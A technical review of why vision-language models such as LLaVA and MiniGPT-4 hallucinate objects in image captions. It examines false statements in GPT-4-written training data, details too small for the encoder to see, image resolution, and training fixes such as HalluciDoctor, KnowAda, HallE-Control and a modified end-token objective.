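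An accurate score can still hide why a model makes errors. For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 124 scenes, each containing an unusual object and missing a typical one. To test perception, they cropped the picture closer to the unusual object and measured how often a model still missed it. To test resistance to misleading text, they left the picture unchanged and began the prompt with a false statement that the object was absent, worded with confidence ranging from "I suspect" to "I am certain". The two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 had almost the same F1 (42.0 and 43.5), but the larger one did better on perception (78.3 against 67.9) and worse on resisting misleading text (14.0 against 21.8). The misleading statements come from the user, so the second test may measure willingness to agree with people as much as reliance on the language prior.

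For captions, the main correction is to report what the model leaves out as well as what it invents. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports caption length and object recall next to CHAIR, and combines recall with precision (one minus $\text{CHAIR}_i$) into an F1 score. Calculated from Datta and Sundararaman's averages, F1 is about 0.85 for LLaVA and about 0.76 for InstructBLIP, which reverses their order on CHAIR. This doesn't settle which model is better, because users' priorities can differ. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some cared more about correct captions and others about complete ones.

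Some newer tests also check for more than COCO's 80 objects. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) uses ALOHa, in which a language model extracts objects of any kind from the caption. *CycleCap* (2026) uses CompreCap, a set of 560 images with labels for attributes and relations as well as objects, so it can detect errors such as a white cat described as black.

Reporting coverage matters most for methods that claim to reduce hallucination. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) found that most existing methods made captions more accurate mainly by leaving out more of what was in the image. Sandhu and colleagues report this trade-off for their own method, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 37% to 23% but halved the length of its captions and reduced object recall from 0.78 to 0.70. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025)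 offers stronger evidence of a real improvement. Its retrained version of LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum response length than the original did at 40%, so shorter answers can't explain the gain.

### A test of whether tuning itself harms grounding

None of these comparisons shows the same model before and after tuning with length and coverage held equal. To isolate a loss of grounding, researchers could start with two copies of one captioning model, tune one on visual instructions, and train the other on more captions for just as long. Both copies would then describe the same photographs, and people would check every claim against the photographs. If the tuned copy made more false claims at the same length and coverage, tuning would have harmed its grounding. If it made more false claims only when it wrote more, tuning would have changed the form of its answers instead.

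Captioning models are bad at writing long descriptions, as MiniGPT-4 was before tuning, so researchers might have to compare short captions, or only the first few objects that each copy names. They would then miss the errors that appear late in long answers.

The nearest published experiment is in *HallE-Control*, where Zhai and colleagues changed only the amount of tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Going from 80,000 to 158,000 samples raised the share of absent objects on CCEval from 19.7% to 25.3%. Coverage and the number of objects per caption stayed almost the same, though captions grew from 92 to 110 words. On all three versions of POPE, however, the model with more data scored slightly better. The experiment has no untuned copy, so it doesn't show whether the captioning model was better grounded before tuning.

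## False statements in the training answers

In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA described more objects that weren't in the images after tuning on 158,000 samples than after tuning on 80,000. GPT-4 wrote those samples without access to the photographs, so one possible cause is that many of the answers are false. Researchers have tested this by counting the false statements, removing them, adding more on purpose, and having a model with access to the images write the answers instead.

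### How a guess becomes a habit

When captions and object boxes leave gaps, a text-only language model fills them with details typical of such scenes. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from LLaVA's data. The answer mentions a few traffic lights that are not in the photograph and says that people have gathered to fly kites, when they are sitting and watching.

Errors like these are easy for a model to learn because they follow a pattern. The language model inside LLaVA was trained on much the same kind of text as GPT-4, so it predicts similar objects in a given scene. Suppose it gives "traffic lights" a probability of 0.2 based on the text so far, and 0.02 when it also uses the image, which shows none. If the training answer mentions traffic lights anyway, the model's error on those words (the negative logarithm of the probability) is 3.9 when it uses the image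 and 1.6 when it doesn't. Training therefore pushes the model to give the image less weight.

A model can learn the content of such answers, for instance that scenes of this kind have traffic lights. It can also learn to state details that the image does not support, which could produce errors about any subject.

### The HalluciDoctor audit

Yu and colleagues used software to check LLaVA's 158,000 samples and MiniGPT-4's 3,500. They split the answers into sentences and extracted the objects, relations and attributes. They used GroundingDINO, a detector that searches an image for objects named in text, to check whether each object was present. For relations and attributes, they used BLIP, a predecessor of BLIP-2, to score how well the text matched the image. They did this only for objects that were present, to avoid counting an invented object twice. The table also includes versions of both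 datasets that they cleaned with their own method.

| Training data | Sentences with an absent object | With a false relation | With a false attribute | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 96.1 |
| LLaVA, cleaned | 8.3% | 20.7% | 17.1% | 87.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% | 70.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, cleaned | 13.3% | 21.7% | 23.8% | 61.8 |

These are shares of sentences, whereas the usual $\text{CHAIR}_s$ counts whole captions, so the two can't be compared directly.

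The figures for relations and attributes are much less reliable than those for objects. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people label about 104,000 caption sentences as correct or incorrect, then tested how well various models could tell them apart. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a correct sentence a higher score than an incorrect one. BLIP averaged 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP may have done better in Yu and colleagues' audit, because the sentences in *HalDec-Bench* come from newer models and their errors are often subtle. The audit's figures of 36.0% and 33.7% could still be much too high or much too low.

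GroundingDINO can also miss a small object and mark a true statement as false. The MiniGPT-4 result calls for caution because Zhu and colleagues had checked those descriptions by hand, so either they missed many errors or the audit counts too many. Yu and colleagues rated 200 samples from the original and cleaned LLaVA data by hand, and the cleaned data had a higher total accuracy score (451 against 371). This confirms that the cleaning removed errors from the original data, but it doesn't give an error rate.

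### What LLaVA's data did to MiniGPT-4

To find out how such data affect a model, Yu and colleagues tuned separate copies of the MiniGPT-4 captioning model on different datasets. They asked each copy for detailed descriptions of 500 photographs that were not in LLaVA's data, and tested it on MME.

| Tuning data | MME perception score | Sentences with an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent |
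|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4's 3,500 samples | 616 | 23.7% | 9.2% |
| The same, cleaned | 660 | 18.6% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA's 158,000 samples | 860 | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| The same, cleaned | 889 | 19.6% | 5.9% |

MiniGPT-4 scored 244 points higher on the MME benchmark when trained on LLaVA's data than on its own, but the share of its sentences that named an absent object rose from 23.7% to 35.0%. This is the clearest measured case of ability and hallucination rising together. The descriptions were of similar length and the error rate per object also rose, so the increase was not only due to the model naming more objects.

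However, the model that scored 616 was a captioning model already tuned on 3,500 descriptions, which had errors of their own. The experiment therefore compares two tuning datasets that differ in size, in who wrote them, in the kinds of question they contain and in how much of their text is false. It doesn't show how often the captioning model hallucinated before any tuning.

Some of the gain in ability may also come from giving answers in a usable form. MME's perception part has ten sets of yes-or-no questions worth 200 points each, and random guessing would earn about 750 points. A score of 616, below that level, suggests that many replies were not usable answers, and LLaVA's data may have helped mainly by teaching the model to answer the question. The 23.7% is also somewhat uncertain, because its table does not specify the type of hallucination. If it is an average over objects, relations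 and attributes, the matching figure for LLaVA's data is 32.0%, still a clear rise.

Yu and colleagues trained only MiniGPT-4's connector, a linear projection. The language model was frozen, so its learned association between streets and traffic lights can't have changed, and the extra hallucinations had to come from the vectors the connector passed to it. Those vectors may have misrepresented the image, or they may have acted like a prompt for more detail than the image supports.

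### Removing the false statements

HalluciDoctor cleans an answer by checking each claim against what several other models report about the image:

1. A parser extracts the answer's claims about objects, attributes and relations, such as "man next to river".
2. ChatGPT turns each claim into a question, in this case "What is the man's proximity to the river?"
3. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 each answer the question from the image.
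4. A small language model called BEM scores how well each reply agrees with the original claim, from 0 to 1, and the method averages the scores.
5. If the average is below 0.5, ChatGPT removes the claim and smooths the sentence, without putting anything in its place.

For claim $a_i$, question $q_i$ and replies $a_i^1, \dots, a_i^m$ from $m$ models, the average is

$$\text{ConScore}_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x=1}^{m} \text{BEM}(a_i, a_i^x \mid q_i)$$

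If the three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the claim is removed. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a description of a girl reading in a living room no longer mentions a bird "perched near the top of the scene" but still mentions three potted plants.

The method relies on models hallucinating in different ways, so that one model rarely confirms a detail another invented. This is only partly true of these three models, because InstructBLIP's training data included LLaVA's samples, and it may have learned some of the errors it was supposed to catch.

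Cleaning LLaVA's data nevertheless had a large effect. The share of sentences that mention an object absent from the image fell from 35.0% to 19.6%, below the share with MiniGPT-4's original data, and the MME perception score rose slightly. For another model, mPLUG-Owl, the share fell from 32.6% to 22.2%. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE also rose, from 63.2% to 68.5%. The cleaned answers are about 9% shorter, but that can't easily explain the gain on POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions.

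Yu and colleagues averaged the hallucination rates over all three types and both ways of counting. The average was 21.7% without cleaning, 16.1% with a threshold of 0.3 and 13.8% with 0.5. Over the same range, the total MME score, which includes reasoning tasks, rose from 1,149 to 1,207. With a threshold of 0.9, the hallucination rate was almost the same (13.6%), but the MME score fell to 739, probably because the method also deleted most of the true statements.

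This is good evidence that something in the removed text was causing hallucinations, since the photographs, the questions and the number of samples stayed the same, but it is weaker evidence that the cause was falsehood. The three checking models would also fail to confirm true details too small for them to detect, so the method must have deleted some of those too. A rival explanation is that hard-to-see details cause many of the hallucinations even when they are true. Yu and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by having people sort the deleted claims into true and false, and then restoring only the true ones.

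### Adding false answers on purpose

In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) falsified some answers themselves, so they knew exactly how many were wrong. They took 100,000 samples from LLaVA-1.5's tuning mixture and had GPT-4o replace some of the answers with wrong ones that would seem plausible to anyone who couldn't see the image. For example, it changed a lobster sandwich to a turkey sandwich and three giraffes to two.

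A version of LLaVA-1.5 built on Llama 3.1 fell from 84.3 to 62.9 on POPE and from 1,480 to 668 on MME perception when half of its training answers were corrupted. These drops are unsurprising because both benchmarks use yes-or-no questions, and a model trained with half of those answers reversed can't do much better than guess. The model lost only 1.5 points on ScienceQA, which is multiple-choice.

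Corrupted answers mostly hurt the model on tasks that used the same answer format. In another experiment, Gou and colleagues corrupted 60% of the data but left the short-answer datasets alone, and the model did about as well on short-answer tests as one trained on clean data. The same was true of multiple-choice questions and of conversation.

The damage was also largely reversible. Gou and colleagues looked for weights that mattered for producing false answers but not true ones. Switching off these weights, 1.4% of the total, raised the average score of the model trained with 60% corruption from 39.1 to 57.1, compared with 61.7 for a model trained on clean data. In a separate experiment, they used a model trained with 50% corruption to classify its own training samples as correct or incorrect. Further training on the samples it classified as correct raised its average score from 49.1 to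 60.2.

So these models could still use the image. They had learned to answer wrongly in certain formats, and a little further training could undo it. LLaVA's errors may have a different effect, because they are guesses scattered among true statements. GPT-4o had the images and generated answers that deliberately contradicted them, which gave the models a consistent pattern to learn and later unlearn.

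There is some evidence that models also learn the content of false statements in their training answers. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) compared the objects that MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl hallucinated when describing the same 2,000 photographs. MiniGPT-4 most often added clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl added people and cars, and only one object was among the ten most frequent hallucinations of both models. The tuning data may explain the difference, since only mPLUG-Owl's included LLaVA's samples, but the two models also differ in their encoders and earlier training.

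Models could also learn to hallucinate from the structure of the training answers. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) proposes the still unconfirmed hypothesis that captions written by GPT-4 follow fixed patterns, and that a model which learns these patterns relies more on its language prior.

### Answers from a writer that sees the image

If the false statements arise because GPT-4 couldn't see the photographs, the obvious remedy is to use a model that can. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V 110,000 COCO images with detailed object annotations. GPT-4V wrote 110,000 conversations and as many descriptions, which make up the LVIS-Instruct4V dataset. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 with the new conversations in place of LLaVA's GPT-4-written data, keeping the architecture and the rest of the training mixture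 the same.

| Model size | Writer of the replaced data | POPE | MME | LLaVA-Bench (in the wild) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | GPT-4, text only | 85.9 | 1,511 | 63.4 | 30.5 |
| 7 billion | GPT-4V | 84.0 | 1,473 | 70.4 | 34.6 |
| 13 billion | GPT-4, text only | 85.9 | 1,531 | 70.7 | 35.4 |
| 13 billion | GPT-4V | 85.3 | 1,572 | 76.7 | 40.2 |

Both models improved on the two benchmarks with open-ended questions, by 6 or 7 points on LLaVA-Bench and by 4 or 5 on MM-Vet. Neither improved on POPE, the only test of hallucination in the comparison. Combining the new data with LLaVA's gave both sizes a POPE score of 86.0, practically the same as before.

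Better data did raise POPE scores in HalluciDoctor, and Gou and colleagues' results suggest why it didn't here. LLaVA-1.5 learns to answer short questions mainly from separate datasets with human-written answers, which Wang, Meng and colleagues didn't change. MiniGPT-4 had no such datasets in the HalluciDoctor experiment, so errors in LLaVA's data could affect its yes-or-no answers too. If this is right, POPE is the wrong test for the swap, and a difference is more likely to appear in long descriptions. Wang, Meng and colleagues don't report CHAIR or any other count of false statements in captions. Their gains on LLaVA-Bench don't show that the model makes fewer false statements, since the benchmark's judge may reward detail whether or not it is true.

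A model given the image also makes mistakes when it writes training answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked answers to 100 questions by hand for *ALLaVA*, a dataset of 1.3 million samples written by GPT-4V. GPT-4V was right 78% of the time when it answered directly and 84% when it described the image first. The original human answers were right 88% of the time. With 100 questions, the gap between 84% and 88% could easily be chance, but at least 12% of the answers were wrong in each case.

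### EVIAN and the limits of a single score

Developers now have much stronger models for checking data than Yu and colleagues had. *Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to judge each kind of statement in an answer separately. A language model first marks the inferences ("creating a cozy atmosphere") and outside knowledge ("a country in Central Europe"), and rewrites the rest as a plain description of the image. A small version of Qwen2.5-VL then scores the logic of the inferences, the accuracy of the outside facts and the consistency of the description with the image, each from 1 to 5. The overall score is the average of the three.

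To test EVIAN, Jia and colleagues built a pool of 300,000 samples and had a language model insert subtle errors into 250,000 of them. A 2-billion-parameter model averaged 70.2 over six benchmarks when trained on the 10,000 samples that EVIAN rated highest, and 63.8 when trained on the whole pool. Training on the original 300,000 samples, without the inserted errors, gave 70.1. EVIAN's selection therefore made up for the inserted errors and matched the original data with a thirtieth of the samples. Because most of the errors are artificial, the study gives no estimate of how many false statements the original datasets contain.

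EVIAN also favours some answers that are less faithful to the image because of how it averages its three scores. An answer with no inferences gets 2 for logic by default, and one with no outside facts gets 2 for accuracy. A plain description that matches the image perfectly therefore scores (2 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 3. An answer with a partly doubtful description (3), a sound inference (4) and a correct fact (5) scores 4 and ranks higher.

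Selecting only on consistency with the image did not work either, giving a POPE score of 68.6, against 75.5 for a random selection and 79.9 for the full method. Jia and colleagues conclude that consistency alone fails to filter out subtle hallucinations, which may be true but doesn't explain why the result was worse than random. The selection may have favoured a narrow range of simple answers, which would give the model less practice with the kind of questions in POPE.

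### How often newer writers are wrong

Researchers have measured error rates in newer data, but they count different things. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked 1,000 captions from each of several machine-written datasets meant for the caption training that precedes instruction tuning. Saito and colleagues labeled individual sentences. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people correct long captions by Gemini 3 Pro and recorded every change. The table groups the results by unit, because a rate per detail can't be compared with a rate per caption.

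| Text | Unit | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B captions | Detail | 24.9% |
| CapsFusion captions | Detail | 14% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M captions | Detail | 4.2% |
| Captions by ShareGPT4V, a 2023 model built to write training captions | Sentence | 26.6% |
| Captions by GPT-5 | Sentence | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro on photographs of everyday scenes and nature | Caption | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro on charts | Caption | 41% |
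| Gemini 3 Pro on screenshots of software | Caption | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro on film stills | Caption | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro on posters | Caption | 90% |

Newer captioning models make far fewer errors per statement, but they also write more, so many of their captions still contain at least one. CapsFusion's captions mention 2.6 details on average and Hunyuan-Recap100M's mention 8.1. The error rate per detail is more than three times as high in CapsFusion, yet 28% of its captions contain an error, compared with 22% of Hunyuan-Recap100M's. Gemini 3 Pro's results look worse partly because Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose images that were likely to cause hallucinations, and because its captions run to about 200 words. The type of image also matters a great deal, with nearly three errors per caption for posters and about one for every three captions for photographs.

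Automatic checks work less well on captions from the newest models. In HalDec-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector overall, with an average AUROC of 79.8%. It scored 85.2% on ShareGPT4V's captions but only 54.2% on its own, which is close to chance. No other model scored above 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's captions, so its errors are hard for all the models tested to detect. A developer who uses the same model to write and verify training answers can expect to miss most of its errors.

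Finding the exact words that are wrong is even harder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked models to mark the false words in each caption and scored their answers by F1. The best score was 0.66 on errors that another model had inserted on purpose, but only 0.13 on the real errors in Gemini 3 Pro's captions. Success on inserted errors, which EVIAN's main test measures, is therefore a poor guide to how well an audit will clean real data.

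## Details the model cannot see, and answers that run too long

Removing false statements would not fix every training answer, because a true answer can include details the model cannot see. Suppose someone looking at the original photograph correctly mentions a cup in the answer. If the cup covers only three pixels once the software has shrunk the photograph, the model can't learn to recognise it from the image, but training still rewards the model for writing "cup".

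### How a true answer teaches guessing

Take an invented set of 100 photographs of dining rooms. There are cups in 80 of them, and the training answers mention cups in exactly those 80. The cups are too small for the image encoder, so its vectors contain no trace of them. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to mentioning a cup. Nothing in its input separates the 80 photographs from the other 20, so unless it memorises individual photographs it has to use the same $q$ for all of them. If $p$ is the share of answers that mention a cup, the average training error is

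$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This error is lowest when $q = p$, so the best the model can do is give "cup" a probability of 0.8, which is how often cups come up in such answers. The error is then 0.50 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. If the encoder had transmitted information about the cups, the error could have fallen to zero.

When the tuned model answers a user, it usually picks the most probable option. Here that is always "cup", so it is wrong in 20 of the 100 rooms. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities doesn't help much, because the model would then mention cups in about 80 rooms, of which 16 have none, and a fifth of its mentions would still be false. Every training answer was correct, so even perfect fact-checking of the training data would not have prevented these errors.

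Real error rates could be higher. Once a sentence begins "On the table there is a", some object has to follow, and the most likely one may have only a 40% chance of being there. Weak visual evidence may also not be enough to prevent the guess. Before the model uses the image, the odds of a cup are 4 to 1. If the image shows a kind of blur that is twice as common in rooms without a cup, the odds only drop to 2 to 1, and the model still guesses "cup".

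Text-only models behave much as this derivation predicts. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) fine-tuned language models to answer questions with one of four letters. In one version, the training answers were spread evenly over the letters, while in another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved towards the mix of answers it had been trained to give to unfamiliar questions.

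For images, the evidence is less direct. Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts to have models describe each of 500 photographs, and recorded which absent objects the models named. About 70% of these mentions were of objects that came up in at least two of the five answers, so the errors are not random. The models could be filling gaps with objects typical of the scene, but they could also be misreading the same shape each time.

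### Where the visual information goes missing

The derivation assumes that the language model never receives the missing detail. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the parts of LLaVA separately. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% on POPE's random version when it had the images, and 99.7% when its language model received a text list of the objects instead. Most of these errors therefore probably come from the encoder or the connector, although the text version is very easy because the model only has to check whether a word is on a list.

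The connector seems to lose little. Jing, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors before and after the connector, and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 72.0% to 70.8%. CLIP by itself did worse than LLaVA. When choosing between a sentence that named an object in the photograph and one that named an absent object, CLIP was right 83.3% of the time. So CLIP's vectors contain more information about the image than its matching scores show, and a poor score doesn't prove that an encoder dropped the object.

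Errors about attributes and relations are harder to blame on the encoder alone. When the language model received the relevant facts as text, its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 75.4% on attributes and from 56.4% to 84.3% on relations, but it still got many questions wrong.

### More data and sharper images

Zhai and colleagues looked for the cause of hallucination in long captions by changing one part of LLaVA at a time. Using a larger language model barely changed the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image, which was 82% with 7 billion parameters, 79% with 13 billion and 82% with 33 billion. However, the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 25.3% to 21.8%.

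They then varied the amount of tuning data, going beyond LLaVA's 158,000 samples to 2.4 million from a dataset called SVIT. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*SVIT*, 2023) had a text-only GPT-4 write these samples, as LLaVA's developers did, but gave it far more information, with an average of 42 region descriptions and 21 labelled objects per image. The resulting detailed descriptions average 361.5 words.

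In a separate experiment, Zhai and colleagues varied image resolution. The table gives both sets of results on CCEval, their test of detailed captions.

| Model | Change | Captions with an absent object | Named objects that are absent | Coverage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 80,000 samples | 72% | 19.7% | 32.7% | 92 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 158,000 samples | 82% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 110 |
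| LLaVA, 7 billion | 2.4 million samples (SVIT) | 87% | 23.3% | 47.5% | 297 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 112 pixels | 79% | 21.7% | 32.0% | 110 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 224 pixels | 74% | 19.3% | 32.8% | 113 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion | 336 pixels | 64% | 16.0% | 33.4% | 109 |

In the results of the data-size experiment, the paper swaps the headings of the two hallucination columns. This is evidently a mistake, because elsewhere it lists the same figures for the 80,000-sample model under the opposite headings.

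The SVIT result is less bad than it looks, because the model's error rate per object was slightly lower than that of the model tuned on 158,000 samples. The SVIT model wrote nearly three times as many words and named twice as many objects. The number of absent objects per caption rose from about 2.4 to 4.2, while the number of correct ones doubled from about 7 to 14. SVIT also includes all the images in Visual Genome, the source of CCEval's 100 test images, so the model had probably trained on descriptions of the test images. This may account for some of the extra coverage.

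On the random version of POPE, by contrast, the SVIT model's accuracy was only 52.3%, compared with 75.8% for the model tuned on 158,000 samples. The SVIT model answered "yes" to 97% of the questions. Training on details the model cannot see could cause this, since a model that has learned to mention typical objects without seeing them might also confirm them when asked. But the cause may instead be that SVIT contains few questions whose answer is "no".

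The resolution experiment is better evidence, because caption length and the number of objects stayed almost the same. For the 112-pixel version, Zhai and colleagues shrank each image and then enlarged it to 224 pixels, which removed fine detail without changing the encoder. The step from 112 to 224 pixels lowered the per-caption rate by only 5 points, which could be chance with 100 images. The full drop of 15 points from 112 to 336 pixels is more convincing, though the 336-pixel version uses a different CLIP encoder.

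The 7-billion-parameter model gained less. At 336 pixels, 79% of its captions still named an absent object. Splitting the image into nine tiles of 224 pixels and encoding each one lowered this to 72%. Both figures are hard to compare with a baseline, because the paper's 224-pixel row for this model exactly repeats the 13-billion-parameter model's 112-pixel results, probably by mistake.

Liu and colleagues also report that hallucination fell considerably when they raised LLaVA-1.5's input to 448 pixels. They conclude that a model can tolerate a few errors in its training data, but learns to hallucinate when the data describes too many details that it cannot make out at its input resolution. They give no count of false statements to support the reported drop, and the model's F1 on the adversarial version of POPE rose only from 84.5 to 85.0.

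Both groups changed the training and testing resolution together. A sharper image makes the training answers easier to learn from, as the derivation requires, but it also helps the model recognise objects at test time. The second effect would reduce hallucination even if training had never taught the model to guess.

### Whether GPT-4 invented the objects

Zhai and colleagues go further and say that GPT-4 added no absent objects to LLaVA's data. They blame the COCO labels that GPT-4 had to work into its descriptions, because many of those labels refer to things that even people struggle to find. Their three examples are a person with only their knees visible, passengers behind the windows of a train, and someone at a table who is hard to spot.

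The HalluciDoctor audit found an absent object in 28.1% of the sentences in LLaVA's data. This seems to contradict the finding above, but the two partly describe the same sentences. The audit relied on an object detector, which is likely to miss the knees and the train passengers too, so some of the 28.1% must be true statements about things that are hard to see.

Three photographs are too few to show that GPT-4 added nothing, however, and the invented traffic lights in HalluciDoctor's example contradict that claim. SVIT's developers checked the data for 20 images by hand and found that about 5% of the questions could have had a better answer. Some errors came from the human annotations, such as a caption that counted three men instead of two. GPT-4 introduced others, such as putting a telephone in the wrong place. Such data contains both kinds of weak grounding, but nobody has measured how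 much of each is in LLaVA's.

### Removing only what the model cannot see

A more direct test keeps the encoder fixed and changes the answers. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, did this with DOCCI, a set of photographs with long descriptions written by people. Their method, KnowAda, works as follows:

1. A language model turns each description into questions, such as how many limousines are parked under the monorail.
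2. The vision-language model answers each question several times from the image.
3. If more than 20% of its answers to a question are wrong, the method treats that detail as unknown to the model.
4. Gemini rewrites the description without the unknown details. "Three limousines", for instance, becomes "vehicles".

The descriptions shrank from 122 words to about 81. Yanuka and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on both versions, split its captions into single claims, and compared these with the human descriptions. The share of claims that contradicted the description fell from 47.2% with the original data to 33.7% with the adapted data. People who checked a smaller sample against the images found a similar drop, from 33.4% to 17.1%. The model's captions also shrank from 109 words to 55 and covered less of the content in the human descriptions (25.8%, down from 33.7%).

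The control experiment weakens this result's support for the derivation. When Yanuka and colleagues removed details at random, the model's captions were again 55 words long, and 34.7% of its claims were contradicted. So 12.5 of the 13.5 points of improvement came without singling out the details that the model couldn't see. They read the remaining one-point difference as proof that unknown details are harmful. That difference is small, though it is in the expected direction, and coverage was also slightly better with the targeted version (25.8% against 23.9%).

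PaliGemma, another model in the study, supports the same reading. Its captions stayed about the same length after the adaptation (62 words before, 65 after), and the share of contradicted claims fell only from 41.6% to 38.3%. Targeting unseen details appears to help by a few points at most when length doesn't change. The effect could be larger if the questions poorly measure what the model sees, since a model can see limousines and still fail to count them. But most of the measured benefit came from shorter, less detailed answers, regardless of which details were left out.

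### Marking the guesses

If a model has learned some words from the image and others from habit, it might be possible to separate the two. Zhai and colleagues tried this with RAM, a model that lists the objects it recognises in a picture. They assumed that LLaVA's encoder would probably miss the same labelled objects that RAM missed, and bracketed those objects in LLaVA's 23,000 detailed descriptions.

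After fine-tuning on these descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA placed its own brackets. The image did not contain 63.9% of the objects inside the brackets and 17.1% of those outside, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary model. The brackets therefore help identify which objects are guesses. But the model may not have needed an estimate of its own uncertainty to place them. Small things such as cups and handbags are probably bracketed more often than tables in the training descriptions, and a model could learn that from the words alone.

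Their main method, HallE-Control, turns this into a dial. It leaves the tuned model frozen and adds one trained matrix $W$ just before the layer that chooses the next word. If $e$ is the vector that reaches that layer, the method replaces it with

$$e' = e + \varepsilon W e$$

During training, $\varepsilon$ is $-1$ for 10,000 new descriptions that GPT-4 wrote using only the objects RAM had recognised, and $+1$ for the 23,000 that also include objects RAM had not recognised. After training, the user can choose any value in between. Zhai and colleagues kept the option of guessing because they think it is sometimes useful. For example, a robot that sees a cat's paw sticking out from under a door should infer the rest of the cat before pushing the door.

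At $-1$, the share of named objects that were absent from the image fell from the ordinary model's 25.3% to 20.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and from 16.0% to 6.4% for the 13-billion-parameter version. Coverage held steady and the captions grew to about 135 words. The larger drop may overstate the improvement, because the 13-billion-parameter version also brackets its guesses, and in the bracket experiment the researchers did not always count bracketed objects as errors. But even the smaller drop shows that a model can write longer captions with a lower share of invented objects when its training descriptions are limited to recognisable objects. This result fits the derivation better than KnowAda's control does.

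### How a model stops

Long answers give a model more chances to guess, so it matters what makes it stop. After each full stop, it effectively chooses between the end token and another sentence. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) studied this choice in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, using 500 of LLaVA's detailed descriptions.

They first measured which parts of the input most affected the next token. For an ordinary word near the end of a description, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier ones together. For the end token, the earlier sentences mattered much more. This suggests that the choice to stop depends on everything the answer has covered so far.

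They then changed the input while keeping the text at the same length:

- When they added noise to the image, so that there was less to recognise, the end token became more probable.
- When they placed a second, unrelated image next to the first, it became less probable.
- When they hid the first 30 tokens of the description from the model, it also became less probable.

The results fit a model that compares the text with the image and tends to stop when the text covers nearly everything it can recognise. A model that had only learned a typical length would not respond this way. Noise might also disturb the model in other ways, but a general disturbance would not explain why the second image and the hidden text moved the probability in the opposite direction.

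Detailed training answers weaken this tendency. Suppose the model has described everything it can recognise, and gives the end token a probability of 0.4 and the word "In" 0.3. The training answer continues with "In the background", followed by some boats too small for the encoder to detect. Training raises the probability of "In" and lowers that of the end token, since the probabilities have to add up to 1. After enough such examples, the model keeps writing when it has nothing left to describe, and fills the extra sentences with guesses. Yue and colleagues found that LLaVA became less likely to produce the end token in the right place as tuning went on.

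### Taking the end token out of the loss

Their remedy is a small change to the training objective. Wherever the training answer continues, they leave the end token out when they calculate the probability of the correct word $y$:

$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's raw score for token $j$. In the example, the probability of "In" becomes 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Training can still raise it, but only by lowering the probabilities of other words, so the end token's score doesn't change. Where the training answer ends, the ordinary objective applies, so the model still learns when to stop.

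Yue and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 for one more round on LLaVA's instruction data with this objective, and tested it on 500 COCO photographs.

| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | Captions with an absent object | Named objects that are absent | Words | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 15.4% | 100.6 | 77.1% |
| After training with the modified objective | 36.8% | 11.3% | 76.2 | 74.3% |

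The data were the same, including any false statements, and further training with the ordinary objective left the hallucination rate about the same. Changing how the end token was treated must therefore have made the difference.

The retrained model's captions are a quarter shorter, which would lower the hallucination rate anyway. But truncating the original model's captions, or adding a length penalty, gave a worse trade-off between hallucination and recall. Of 367 objects that the original model named and the retrained one left out, 71.7% were not in the image. The retrained model seems to end its captions close to the point where it would start guessing.

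Using the objective for the original LLaVA's entire instruction tuning caused a larger drop in recall, from 64.8% to 55.9%. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 35.4% to 24.2%.

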